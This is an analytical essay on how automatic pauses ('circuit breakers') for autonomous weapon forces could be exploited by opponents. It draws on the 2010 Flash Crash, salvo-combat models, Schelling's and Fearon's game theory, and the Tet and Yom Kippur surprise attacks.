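# How pauses by autonomous military forces can be exploited

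## What is a halt for autonomous forces, and who has proposed one?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. An autonomous force consists of such weapons and the sensors, communications and software that support them. A halt temporarily stops or restricts what that force does. It may bind one side or both, and it differs from a ceasefire, which people agree to or declare, because a machine can start it. A few writers on military technology have proposed automatic halts modeled on the circuit breakers that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast. They want to keep two autonomous forces from turning a small clash into a large one before any commander understands what is happening. However, an opponent will also know about the halt and can plan for it.

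*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) starts from the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive. A remotely operated drone falls outside this definition if a person still chooses the target and decides to fire (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A French specialist makes the point in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine arguably falls inside it, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Air defences that fire at incoming missiles by themselves are harder to classify. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call them automatic, because they repeat pre-programmed actions against inanimate targets within tight limits, but concede that many systems sit in a grey area.

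### How a flash war could start

Suppose that two states have massed drone swarms on either side of a disputed border during a political crisis. One side's control software mistakes sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket motor. The swarm may be destroyed if it waits for confirmation, so the software orders some drones to scatter and others to fire. The second state now faces a real attack. Its government tightened its defence policy the week before to look tough in negotiations, and programmed its drones to strike the source of any shot across the border. Their strike reaches a threshold in the first state's code, which triggers a larger one. Perhaps a minute has passed, and officers on both sides are still reading the first alert.

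The sun glint in this story comes from Altmann and Sauer. The hard-coded red lines come from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where the chain of responses ends in a global war that kills almost everyone. That ending depends on fleets of tens of millions of drones under almost complete machine control, but the first few steps need only two forces that each react quickly to the other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "flash war" for such a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks, which moves too quickly for people to step in.

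Nobody has observed a flash war, so the case for expecting one rests on reasoning. Altmann and Sauer point to Cold War false alarms, when early-warning systems reported a nuclear attack because of sunlight on clouds or a training tape. People caught those errors because they had time to double-check, 10 to 30 minutes for a ballistic missile and several hours for a bomber. Swarms at close quarters would not leave them that time, and the two sides cannot test beforehand how their software will interact. Altmann and Sauer accept that a flash war requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

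Michael Horowitz, who writes mainly about nuclear forces, is less alarmed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) finds no evidence to support an empirical assessment, and he objects that many of the frightening arguments have militaries acting against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders want to keep control of escalation. This is a good reason to doubt that states will hand everything over to machines at once, but a weaker reason to think they will hold back under competition. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if rivals delegated decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, repeats Work's question in an interview with 80,000 Hours and says he does not know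 how anyone would put a speed limit on warfare in practice.

### The Flash Crash and the idea of a circuit breaker

Most of these writers cite the sudden fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010 as a precedent. Prices had been sliding since the morning, and by 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, was down about 3.9 per cent. It then suddenly dropped another 573 points, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The official report traced the plunge to one firm's automated program, designed to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index). In the minutes before 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, into a market with too few buyers. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned,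 and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to a passage from the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

Those five seconds are the best evidence anyone has for circuit breakers. No official had to notice the problem or make a decision, and a very short pause was apparently enough to break the loop. But this is a single case, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. The intervention was also narrower than later retellings suggest. Official findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report* show that the existing market-wide breakers did not trigger that day, although Altmann and Sauer write that circuit breakers set in and suspended high-speed trading. In June the SEC approved a new rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*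 (2010) reported.

The military comparison also assumes more certainty than there is about how much fast algorithms were to blame for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) examined transaction records and concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a later version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues report that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. If both findings hold, programs behaving much as they did on a quiet day still worsened a crash that something else had started. A weapons system could likewise pass every test of normal behaviour and still add to an escalation.

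Within a few years, the idea was applied to weapons. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) already used the phrase "flash war", and recommended "human circuit breakers" to stop an autonomous system that had begun to fail. Its example was the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots. The operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it did so again. A breaker of this kind can stop only one's own weapons, and only if the link to them still works and somebody is quick enough to use it. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have, and he later told 80,000 Hours that there is "no good way" to do the same in war.

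### The proposal of Brown, Gould and Hamilton

In 2025 Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton tried to design the kind of halt that Scharre thought impossible. Brown commands a US infantry battalion, Gould is a doctoral student in mathematics and former quantitative analyst, and Hamilton, a former soldier and bond trader, lectures on military leadership at Oxford. Their article *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, begins by arguing that human oversight may delay escalation without preventing it. In its example, an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border, and lists some defensive options. The commander has minutes to decide, cannot verify the warning, and will probably approve what the machine recommends. Brown, Gould and Hamilton therefore look for a mechanism that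 would act on all sides at once.

They would first define an "escalation metric" that combines measures such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts, and the variety of weapons in use. International arms treaties would then require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to this metric. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, as a precedent for cooperation on that scale. If a battle escalated too rapidly, the circuit breaker would activate across all autonomous weapons and all AI systems that advise commanders, and would pause or scale back offensive action. Intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do next.

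The three authors leave much of their proposal unspecified. They set no threshold, give no formula for adding up combatants, fronts and weapons, and do not say how long a pause lasts or what ends it. They suggest that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office simulate escalation and test breakers, but they report no simulations of their own. It is also unclear whether a battery that shoots down incoming missiles would keep firing. The word "offensive" implies that it would, which would make this a defence-preserving halt (one that stops attacks and leaves sensing and protection running). But the breaker applies to every autonomous weapon, and the authors expressly exempt only ISTAR.

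Their account of the Flash Crash also needs correcting. They say the Dow fell by over 9 per cent in five minutes, but according to the SEC's figures the sudden drop was about 5.5 per cent of the index's level at 2:42, and the rest of the loss had built up earlier in the day. They also call high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers, which the studies by Kirilenko and colleagues do not support. The proposal depends on neither claim, only on the weaker point that automated systems can amplify a shock.

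Brown, Gould and Hamilton themselves raise the more serious problem that a halt could favour an aggressor who achieves key objectives without setting off the breaker. An army that attacked on one front, with few kinds of weapon, and brought up its reinforcements gradually would score low on their metric all the way to its objective. They reply that designers could make the metric sensitive to subtler aggression, and that the rules could allow defenders a proportionate response. But a more sensitive metric would trip the breaker more often, including when an opponent wants it tripped. An exception for defenders would also require a machine to identify the defender when that is hardest to do.

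Finally, proponents of a halt argue that it is worth risking short-term tactical defeats for the defending forces to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. This is persuasive if the fighting began by accident and neither government wanted it. But if the skirmish was the start of a planned invasion, the defender has accepted a defeat while the invader has given up nothing.

### The five parts of a halt

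A halt involves five choices. The trigger is the measured condition that starts it. The scope is what must stop and what may continue. The duration is how long the stop lasts. The restart rule is what ends it, whether a clock, a human order or the agreement of both sides. The last choice is whom the halt binds. The two market halts from 2010 specify all five, and the military proposal specifies about half.

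| | E-mini pause, May 2010 | Single-share rule, June 2010 | Brown, Gould and Hamilton, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exchange's test for a cascade of falling prices | 10 per cent price move within five minutes | Escalation metric rises too rapidly; no threshold given |
| Scope | One futures contract | One company's shares | Offensive action by autonomous weapons and AI advisory systems; ISTAR continues |
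| Duration | Five seconds | Five minutes | "Temporarily" |
| Restart | Trading resumes after the pause | Trading resumes after the five minutes | Not given |
| Whom it binds | Everyone trading that contract on the exchange | Everyone trading that share on US exchanges | Every state that joins the treaty |

These missing details matter a great deal to a military planner because a halt's scope, duration and restart together determine the exposure window, the time during which a force is less able to defend itself or respond. A five-second pause in which interceptors keep working exposes a force very little, while an open-ended one that also shuts down air defences exposes it to almost any attack.

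The largest difference between markets and wars, which the row on whom the halt binds does not show, is that an exchange controls the place where trading happens. When it stops accepting orders, no one can trade there, so it needs neither traders' consent nor a later check that they complied. Brown, Gould and Hamilton admit that combat has no such central control, which would make a traditional circuit breaker impractical. Altmann and Sauer had already argued in 2017 that automatic safeguards work on a stock exchange because an overarching authority enforces shared rules, and that international politics has no such authority.

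The treaty is meant to fill that gap by putting the same breaker into each state's weapons. But every state would then have to trust its opponent's software. Altmann and Sauer discuss this problem for a ban on autonomous weapons, and their reasoning applies here too. No state will let foreigners inspect the code that runs its weapons, and if one did, it could change the code back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Altmann and Sauer suggest tamper-resistant recorders that would let investigators reconstruct events later. Recorders might deter cheating if both sides expect to survive the crisis politically, but they would not restore ground lost to a side that kept shooting. The breaker would also be installed only in AI systems, so it would not stop crewed tanks or recall a missile already in flight.

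### What was in use in 2026

Countries have had air and missile defences that can fire without a human decision on each shot since at least the 1980s, Scharre told 80,000 Hours, but they have seldom used these automatic modes in combat. Defense One counted at least 30 countries that had deployed defensive systems with such modes, under human supervision, by 2015. Autonomous attack was much rarer. Scharre said the tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled and barely cooperated with one another.

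That had begun to change by 2026. In July a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* summarises New York Times reporting on the strike. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone towards the area and that an onboard AI system had then reportedly picked what to hit. In November activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any count of such attacks is rough, because public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

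A limited search of public sources found no state that fields an automatic halt shared with an opponent, and diplomacy was not close to producing one. On 21 November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main UN forum on the subject, gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The forum works by consensus, so any one member can block the kind of treaty a shared halt would need. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, under which states would exchange information about the systems they deploy but would not have to stop them.

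No shared halt is in service, so there are no examples of an opponent exploiting one, and the evidence has to come from older wars, markets and safety engineering. An opponent might strike during a halt, when the halted force is less able to defend itself or respond. It might deliberately create the condition that triggers a halt in order to freeze a defence (a provoked halt). Either side might also attack sooner than it otherwise would because it expects a halt to begin (a pre-halt rush).

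## When does a halt give an opponent an advantage?

An opponent can exploit a halt only if it can act while the halted force cannot, and can finish before that force recovers. Neither army gains an advantage if both stop everything for an hour. An army that stops alone for a tenth of a second is exposed, but an enemy could complete almost nothing in that time.

A one-sided halt is the easiest to exploit. Suppose a state suspends its drones because they have begun to misidentify targets. Its enemy has not agreed to stop, and if it was already attacking, it can continue against weaker resistance without even knowing about the halt.

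A halt that both sides obey is far safer, though it may still favour one of them. Missiles already in the air when the halt begins will still hit if the halt has also switched off the interceptors. Under the AI-only treaty proposed for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an army that relies on crewed tanks would also give up less than one that relies on drone swarms.

If one side breaks a mutual halt, the other is as exposed as it would be under a one-sided halt, and probably less watchful, because it believed the fighting had stopped. But it can resume fighting as soon as it notices the breach, if the rules and its software allow. The side that broke the halt may therefore have much less time to exploit it than the halt's official length suggests.

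### What a lapse in defence costs

The salvo model gives a rough idea of how much a force loses when its defences are off. Hughes (1992) used it in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* to compare warships that fight with guided missiles. Hughes's equations have since become a standard way to understand cruise-missile combat, according to Wills (2022).

Older models of naval gunnery treated a battle as steady attrition. In one that Hughes describes, each fleet destroys enemy strength equal to a tenth of its own in each interval, so a fleet that missed one turn against an equal opponent would lose about 10 per cent of its strength. Missiles arrive all at once, and a single ship may carry enough to disable several others, so a missile fleet that misses one turn can lose everything. Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, therefore described salvo warfare as an exchange of pulses rather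 than a continuous process, in a set of "laws" published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1991).

For a single salvo, the equation is:

units lost = (attackers × accurate shots each − defenders × interceptions each) ÷ hits needed to disable a unit

An accurate shot is one that would hit if nobody intercepted it. A unit counts as lost when it can no longer fight, even if it stays afloat. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the size of the force.

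Suppose ten attackers each fire three accurate shots at ten defenders. Each defender can intercept 2.5 shots, and one hit disables it. The defenders stop 25 of the 30 shots, and the other five disable five units. If the defence works at only 80 per cent, perhaps because some interceptors are still waiting for clearance to restart, it stops 20 shots and the other ten disable the whole force.

| State of the defending force | Shots stopped | Shots that get through | Units lost, out of 10 | Free to fire back? |
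|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 25 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Defence at 80 per cent | 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes, before the salvo lands |
| Full halt | 0 | 30 | 10 | No |
| Offence-only halt | 25 | 5 | 5 | No |

Losing a fifth of the defence doubles the losses because every extra shot that gets through disables another unit. In this example, a full halt is no worse than an 80 per cent defence, but only because the chosen numbers mean the force loses all ten of its units either way. If each attacker fired 2.5 accurate shots, the force would lose no units with a full defence, five with an 80 per cent defence, and ten with a full halt.

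Tougher units would also help, because armour keeps working during a halt, which can switch off interceptors. If each unit took two hits to disable, the original salvo would disable 2.5 units against a full defence and five against a defence at 80 per cent. Hughes calls this toughness staying power and considers it the feature of a ship that depends least on the particulars of a battle.

An offence-only halt leaves the defenders at a disadvantage when it ends, although the table shows that they lose no more units than they would without it. Suppose that the two forces are identical, with ten units each. If they fire at the same moment, each loses five units and they remain equal. If only the attackers fire, the defenders have five units left when the halt ends, and the attackers still have ten. The five defenders can fire 15 shots, but the ten attackers can stop 25, so the reply destroys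 nothing. A second salvo during the halt would destroy the remaining defenders, who can stop only 12.5 of the 30 shots. The attackers may not have one ready, because a ship can fire all its missiles in the first.

Hughes drew the same lesson from the Pacific war. He estimated that in 1942 the aircraft of one carrier could put about one enemy carrier out of action. On that basis, three carriers that strike first against two disable both and lose none. But if the two strike first, the larger fleet is left with one carrier and can no longer win. A halt that stops only the larger fleet would give the smaller one the chance to strike first.

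*An Analysis of Small Navy Tactics Using a Modified Hughes' Salvo Model* (Tiah, 2007) reached a similar result for four frigates against 12 smaller corvettes. In a straight exchange of missiles, the frigates disabled 54 per cent of the corvettes, but all four were lost. When they split up, carried more missiles and achieved surprise, they disabled all 12 and lost two. Tiah changed several things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the value of surprise, but it suggests that the weaker side may have the most to gain from breaking a halt, since it expects to lose a straight exchange.

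In 2006 a missile from a battery on the Lebanese shore hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit. The ship had considerable defensive armament, but its missile defences were inactive because it was difficult to tell friend from foe while Israeli aircraft were operating nearby, according to a defence analyst's account that Tiah cites. This precaution against hitting its own side had the same effect as a halt, although a single case cannot confirm the equation.

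The equation ignores time, chance and the number of missiles left after a salvo. Hughes also assumes that both sides are within range, that shots spread evenly over the targets, and that interceptors never miss until the salvo exceeds their capacity. Tiah replaces this last assumption with a generic figure from past naval engagements, in which defenders defeat 68 per cent of the accurate missiles they engage. In the worked example, another eight shots would get through and the defenders would lose all ten units even without a halt. A halt adds no losses when the defence is already too weak to save any units, so the harm it does depends on how good the defence was beforehand.

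Hughes reports one check of his equations against 14 battles from the two world wars. The equations reproduced the main features of a battle fairly well once the analyst knew who had fired, when, and how often they hit. Without that knowledge, they could not predict the result. The ships in those battles used guns, torpedoes and aircraft, so they are weak evidence about drone swarms, and the exact losses in the table deserve little trust. The sudden jump in losses when a nearly sufficient defence weakens is more plausible, because it requires only a large salvo and a limited number of interceptions. The equation treats every shot as expendable, so it fits one-way attack drones better than drones that return to base.

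### How long the window lasts

The exposure window may outlast the halt itself, since software may have to reload and radars may have to find their targets again.

A missile flying at 300 metres a second from a launcher 100 kilometres away takes about five and a half minutes to arrive. If an enemy launches it just as a five-minute halt begins, it arrives shortly after the halt ends. But if the defences need another minute to restart, the missile arrives about half a minute before they are ready.

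Early detection can close this gap. If the defender's radar detects the launch immediately and the rules allow the defender to cancel the halt, its defences are running again within about a minute, long before the missile arrives. But if the radar first detects the missile 20 kilometres away, the missile will hit in 67 seconds, which leaves about seven seconds to recognise the breach and order the restart.

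Nobody could rely on a person to make that decision in seven seconds. The automatic defence modes that Scharre described to 80,000 Hours exist for such moments. If a halt turned them off until a human ordered them back on, it would restore the delay they avoid.

An attacker could also launch before the halt. With a five-second halt and a one-minute restart, a missile would arrive during the halt or restart if it was launched between about four and a half and five and a half minutes before the halt began. This is practical only if the attacker can predict when the halt will start or cause it (a provoked halt).

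Different operations need very different amounts of time. The figures below are orders of magnitude, and real operations vary widely.

| Operation | Rough time needed | Five-second halt | Five-minute halt | One-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared cyber attack | Seconds | May fit | Fits | Fits |
| One missile salvo from 100 km | Five to six minutes | Only with an earlier launch | Fits if restart is slow | Fits |
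| Exchange of several salvoes | Hours | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Ground offensive | Days | Does not fit | Does not fit | Opening moves only |

The cyber figure covers only the attack itself. An intruder may need months to get into a network, but can do that before the halt and wait. An attack lasting a few seconds might cause little physical damage, but it could corrupt the software that restarts the defences, prolonging the halt and giving slower weapons time to strike. By contrast, a tank column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers only 2.5 kilometres in five minutes. Its commander would gain little from a short halt unless missiles or drones cleared the way during it.

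This suggests keeping military halts as short as the five-second E-mini pause. But commanders who must find out whether an attack is real will need at least a few minutes. A missile salvo could land in that time, so a halt that also switches off interceptors is hard to justify.

### Why each side may doubt the halt

A halt can fail even between two governments that would both prefer to obey it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Brown, Gould and Hamilton use this dilemma to explain why a military AI might escalate, but the same reasoning can undermine the circuit breaker they propose.

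Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two sides that fear each other might attack although neither wants to. He examined whether their fear might multiply, with one side worrying about being attacked, the other worrying about that worry, and so on until somebody fires. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar, and each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

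Schelling's version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) gives each side a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 if it is attacked while it waits. Peace is the best result for both, so neither would attack if each were sure the other wouldn't. Schelling then adds some chance that a side will attack anyway, through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war.

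Suppose a government puts this chance at 20 per cent. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it waits and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it attacks, so it waits. At 60 per cent, the expected payoff is 0.1 for waiting and 0.2 for attacking, so it attacks. The two payoffs are equal at 50 per cent.

Schelling found that fear does not multiply between players who calculate in this way and know each other's odds. Either the original doubt is enough to make one of them attack, and the other expects this and attacks too, or nobody attacks. The gradual spiral appears only if people become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened, without working out their best move. Autonomous weapons could behave like the calculating players if their software compares expected losses, or more like the frightened ones if it raises its alert level whenever the other side does.

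A halt makes an unanswered strike more valuable. Schelling's break-even level of doubt is 1 minus the value of such a strike, provided that the victim loses as much as the attacker gains. If a halt raised that value from 0.5 to 0.9, the break-even point would drop from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. A government that had tolerated a 20 per cent chance of attack before the halt would now have a reason to strike first. These payoffs are invented, and no government knows its rival's odds so precisely, but any halt that disarms its members lowers the break-even point.

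Schelling's remedy is for a state to visibly weaken its own capacity for surprise. It may even benefit from improving the enemy's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same reasoning, each side in a halt benefits when its opponent can see an attack coming and survive it.

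Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a country that fears for its ability to retaliate is more likely to accept risky forms of automation. Their argument is about nuclear forces, but a government that expected to be helpless during a halt might respond similarly. It might keep some autonomous weapons outside the agreement or program them to retaliate on their own, which would bring back the danger that the halt was supposed to remove.

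In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon shows that trust can fail even when each side knows what the other wants. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Dealing with each other repeatedly does not help, because a dead victim cannot punish the killer. This is less true when an attack during a halt could destroy only a few drones, because the victim could still retaliate and refuse the next halt.

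Fearon also works out when striking first becomes too tempting for any peaceful settlement to hold. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and that each would suffer losses worth 0.15 in a war. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if it strikes second. A will keep the peace only if its share of the territory is at least 0.6 − 0.15, or 0.45. B will keep the peace only if A's share is no more than 0.4 + 0.15, or 0.55, so any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold.

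Now suppose that a halt makes surprise more effective, so that A has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and 30 per cent if it strikes second. A wants at least 0.55 of the territory, and B will concede no more than 0.45. Both would still rather split the territory evenly than fight a war in which neither had the advantage of striking first, but neither can trust the other to respect the split. In general, no settlement is self-enforcing when a side's chance of winning is higher if it strikes first than if it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

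Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. Even in July 1914, European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they did not think that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace for years with the same weapons, and they saw political disadvantages in going first. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

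That caution also applies to halts, but less strongly. A military halt would begin after shooting had started, when a government may already have suffered much of the political damage of going to war. It would also create a sudden, brief vulnerability, whereas the leaders of 1914 had years to get used to theirs. But breaking a halt in view of sensors would make the aggressor easier to identify. A government that cares about allies or public opinion may prefer to wait, unless it expects the first salvo to be decisive.

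Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, which states fight to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A side that believed its opponent was using a halt to rearm might therefore break the halt, even if its own defences remained fully intact.

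## Have truces and holidays helped surprise attacks succeed?

Human armies have long paused for festivals and truces, and their enemies have sometimes attacked during the pause. Two of the best-documented surprise attacks of the last century came on holidays. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, its guerrilla allies in the South, attacked across South Vietnam during the lunar new year of 1968, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur in 1973. People often blame much of the defenders' lack of readiness on the holiday. But an army can be unready because its soldiers have gone home, because nobody is paying attention to the warnings, or because its leaders have concluded that no attack is coming. Knowing which of these causes left the defenders unready matters for autonomous forces, because drones do not go home for holidays.

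### The Tet Offensive, 1968

Tet, the lunar new year, is Vietnam's most important holiday, and by 1968 both sides in the war customarily observed a truce over it. On 14 January, Hanoi's leaders set their attack for midnight between the first and second days of the festival. Attacking then would break their own ceasefire pledge and might anger the city dwellers they hoped would rise against the government. But they expected more than half of South Vietnam's soldiers to be on leave, and thought this advantage too great to forgo, according to *Staying the Course*, a volume of the US Army's official history (Villard 2017).

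The allies had already cut back the truce. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, expected an offensive and wanted no truce, but South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, had publicly promised 48 hours. Cosmas (2009), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968*, describes how they settled on 36 hours and then excluded the northern provinces, where Westmoreland thought the main blow would fall. The truce began at 6 p.m. on 29 January and lasted about six hours, because some Communist units were using a different calendar from Hanoi's and attacked a day early. Thieu cancelled it at ten the next morning. The main assault came in the early hours of 31 January, at least 14 hours after the cancellation.

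Fourteen hours was enough time for soldiers still at their posts to prepare. American units had stayed on duty over the holiday, and after the early attacks Westmoreland told all his commanders to expect more that night. The US Seventh Air Force put its bases on maximum alert. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Warning of the Tet Offensive in South Vietnam*, an interagency report of April 1968, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence director later said that the alert had saved Tan Son Nhut, the large air base at Saigon. But thousands of South Vietnamese soldiers had already gone on leave, and their commanders could not get them back in time. Outside the northern zone, most South Vietnamese units were at about half strength, according to Cosmas. The exposure window for these units outlasted the halt because a soldier on leave takes far longer to return than a radar takes to restart.

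At half strength, the South Vietnamese army had more of its troops on duty than was usual for Tet when the 1968 offensive began. Normally only about a fifth stayed for the holiday, but President Thieu had promised to keep half. Villard's figures show that leave varied a great deal by region.

| Part of South Vietnam | Warning of an attack | South Vietnamese troops on leave |
|---|---|---|
| Far north | Specific | Few, because commanders severely cut leave |
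| Western highlands | Specific | Few, for the same reason |
| Central coast and Saigon region | Many signs, but no firm date | About half |
| Mekong Delta | Almost none | About three-quarters |

It is hard to tell from these differences whether leave helped the attackers, because the commanders who received specific warnings were also the ones who cancelled leave. No region had good warning and many soldiers on leave, or poor warning and few on leave. Nor did the attackers always do better where more soldiers were away. They held on longest in Hue, where it took most of a month to expel them. Hue is in the north, where few soldiers were on leave and the allies had called off the truce. But Hanoi had also assigned three regiments to overrun the city and a fourth to open a supply route, which may have mattered more than leave.

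The allies had plenty of warning of an attack. From October 1967 their troops repeatedly captured documents about a "general offensive" and a popular uprising in the cities. On 8 December a CIA report warned of an all-out attack on cities and towns. A second CIA report two days later made a similar argument but predicted horrific losses for the Viet Cong, which relieved officials at the American headquarters, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of January 25*. By 20 January Westmoreland was telling Washington that the enemy might attack before, during or after Tet. He was right, but his forecast was too broad to be much help in deciding which soldiers could go home.

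Few officials expected an attack during the Tet holiday, since it would offend the people the Communists wanted to win over. To that extent, the custom of a truce misled them. But they also found it hard to believe that the enemy would attack the cities at all, because the allies were strongest there. Phillip Davidson, Westmoreland's intelligence chief, later said that even if he had known the exact plan, it was so preposterous that he probably could not have convinced anybody of it. Earlier "great offensives" had also appeared in Communist propaganda and come to nothing. Officials would have had these doubts about an attack on the cities even if there had been no holiday.

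The holiday also allowed large numbers of Viet Cong to enter the cities without causing alarm, according to the CIA report.

In two days, at least 84,000 Communist troops struck five of South Vietnam's six autonomous cities, 36 provincial capitals and 64 district towns. They destroyed no large allied unit, could not hold what they took for long, and set off no uprising. The first month of fighting killed more than 2,100 American and 4,000 South Vietnamese soldiers. The American command, which was not a neutral source, put Communist deaths at nearly 50,000. Cosmas concludes that the offensive nevertheless shocked the American public and set President Lyndon Johnson's administration on a course of de-escalation, though he doubts that Hanoi planned this effect. The scale of the attacks and the preceding months of optimistic official reports probably contributed more to it than the number of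 South Vietnamese soldiers on leave.

### The attack on Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement, when traffic stops and normal broadcasting ceases in Israel. Egypt and Israel had stopped their previous round of fighting in August 1970, and no new truce was due to start that October. Egyptian and Syrian planners chose the holiday as the perfect moment for a surprise attack, according to BBC News' *Legacy of 1973 Arab-Israeli war reverberates 40 years on*. HistoryNet gives a more practical reason, that the tides and currents in the Suez Canal suited a crossing that day, and notes that historians disagree about whether Egypt picked the holy day on purpose.

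Israel's army needed at least 48 hours' notice to mobilise its reservists, who made up about 80 per cent of its ground forces. In 1973 it got ten hours, according to Bar-Joseph's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (2009). The decisive warning came at 4 a.m. from Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to President Anwar Sadat of Egypt who was secretly working for Israeli intelligence. Mobilisation began about five hours later. When the attack came at around 2 p.m., only three of the Sinai division's 300 tanks were in position, and others were as far as 100 kilometres from the front. About 450 soldiers held the line of forts along the Suez Canal against an Egyptian force that Israeli analysts put at 100,000, according to The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*.

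The holiday caused little of this. The reservists were missing because the government had not yet called them up, and it would not have done so on an ordinary Saturday either. Bar-Joseph blames organisational mistakes for the tanks being out of position. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had put the army on high alert as a precaution, according to Ynetnews' *Heading for Suez Canal*, although Military Intelligence dismissed the warnings.

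Israeli Military Intelligence dismissed the warning signs because its senior analysts believed that Egypt would avoid war until it had aircraft that could attack Israeli air bases and missiles that could deter Israel from bombing deep inside Egypt. In October 1973, Egypt still had neither. The analysts had watched troops gather on both fronts, and King Hussein of Jordan had personally warned Prime Minister Golda Meir ten days before the war. Yet a day before the attack, they still rated the likelihood of war as "low". Their belief would have misled them just as much in a week without a holiday.

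The holiday may even have helped Israel. The encyclopedia article *Yom Kippur War* calls the choice of date a miscalculation, because the men Israel needed were all at home or in synagogue, which saved many hours of mobilisation. Empty roads would also have helped. Bar-Joseph's timetable is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Mobilisation began at about 9 a.m. on Saturday, and by Sunday evening, roughly 33 hours later, enough reservists had arrived to prevent any further Arab advance. The army's plans allowed 48 hours, but presumably for an orderly mobilisation rather than a scramble, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

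The attackers made large gains at first. The Egyptians crossed the canal without resistance, and by Sunday morning they had 90,000 soldiers and 850 tanks on the far side. Israel's Sinai division lost about two-thirds of its tanks overnight. On the Golan Heights, Israel had reinforced its garrison before the war, and its 177 tanks held well at first against more than 600 Syrian ones. By the early hours of Sunday, the Syrians had broken through the southern half of that front. About 600 Israeli soldiers died in the first 30 hours, the heaviest losses Israel had ever suffered in so short a time.

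The advantage did not last. Once its reserves arrived, Israel counter-attacked on the Golan and recaptured most of the lost ground within two days. On 14 October the Egyptians tried to push further into the Sinai and lost nearly 250 tanks, while Israel lost about 25. By the end of the war the Israeli army was 101 kilometres from Cairo and had Damascus within artillery range.

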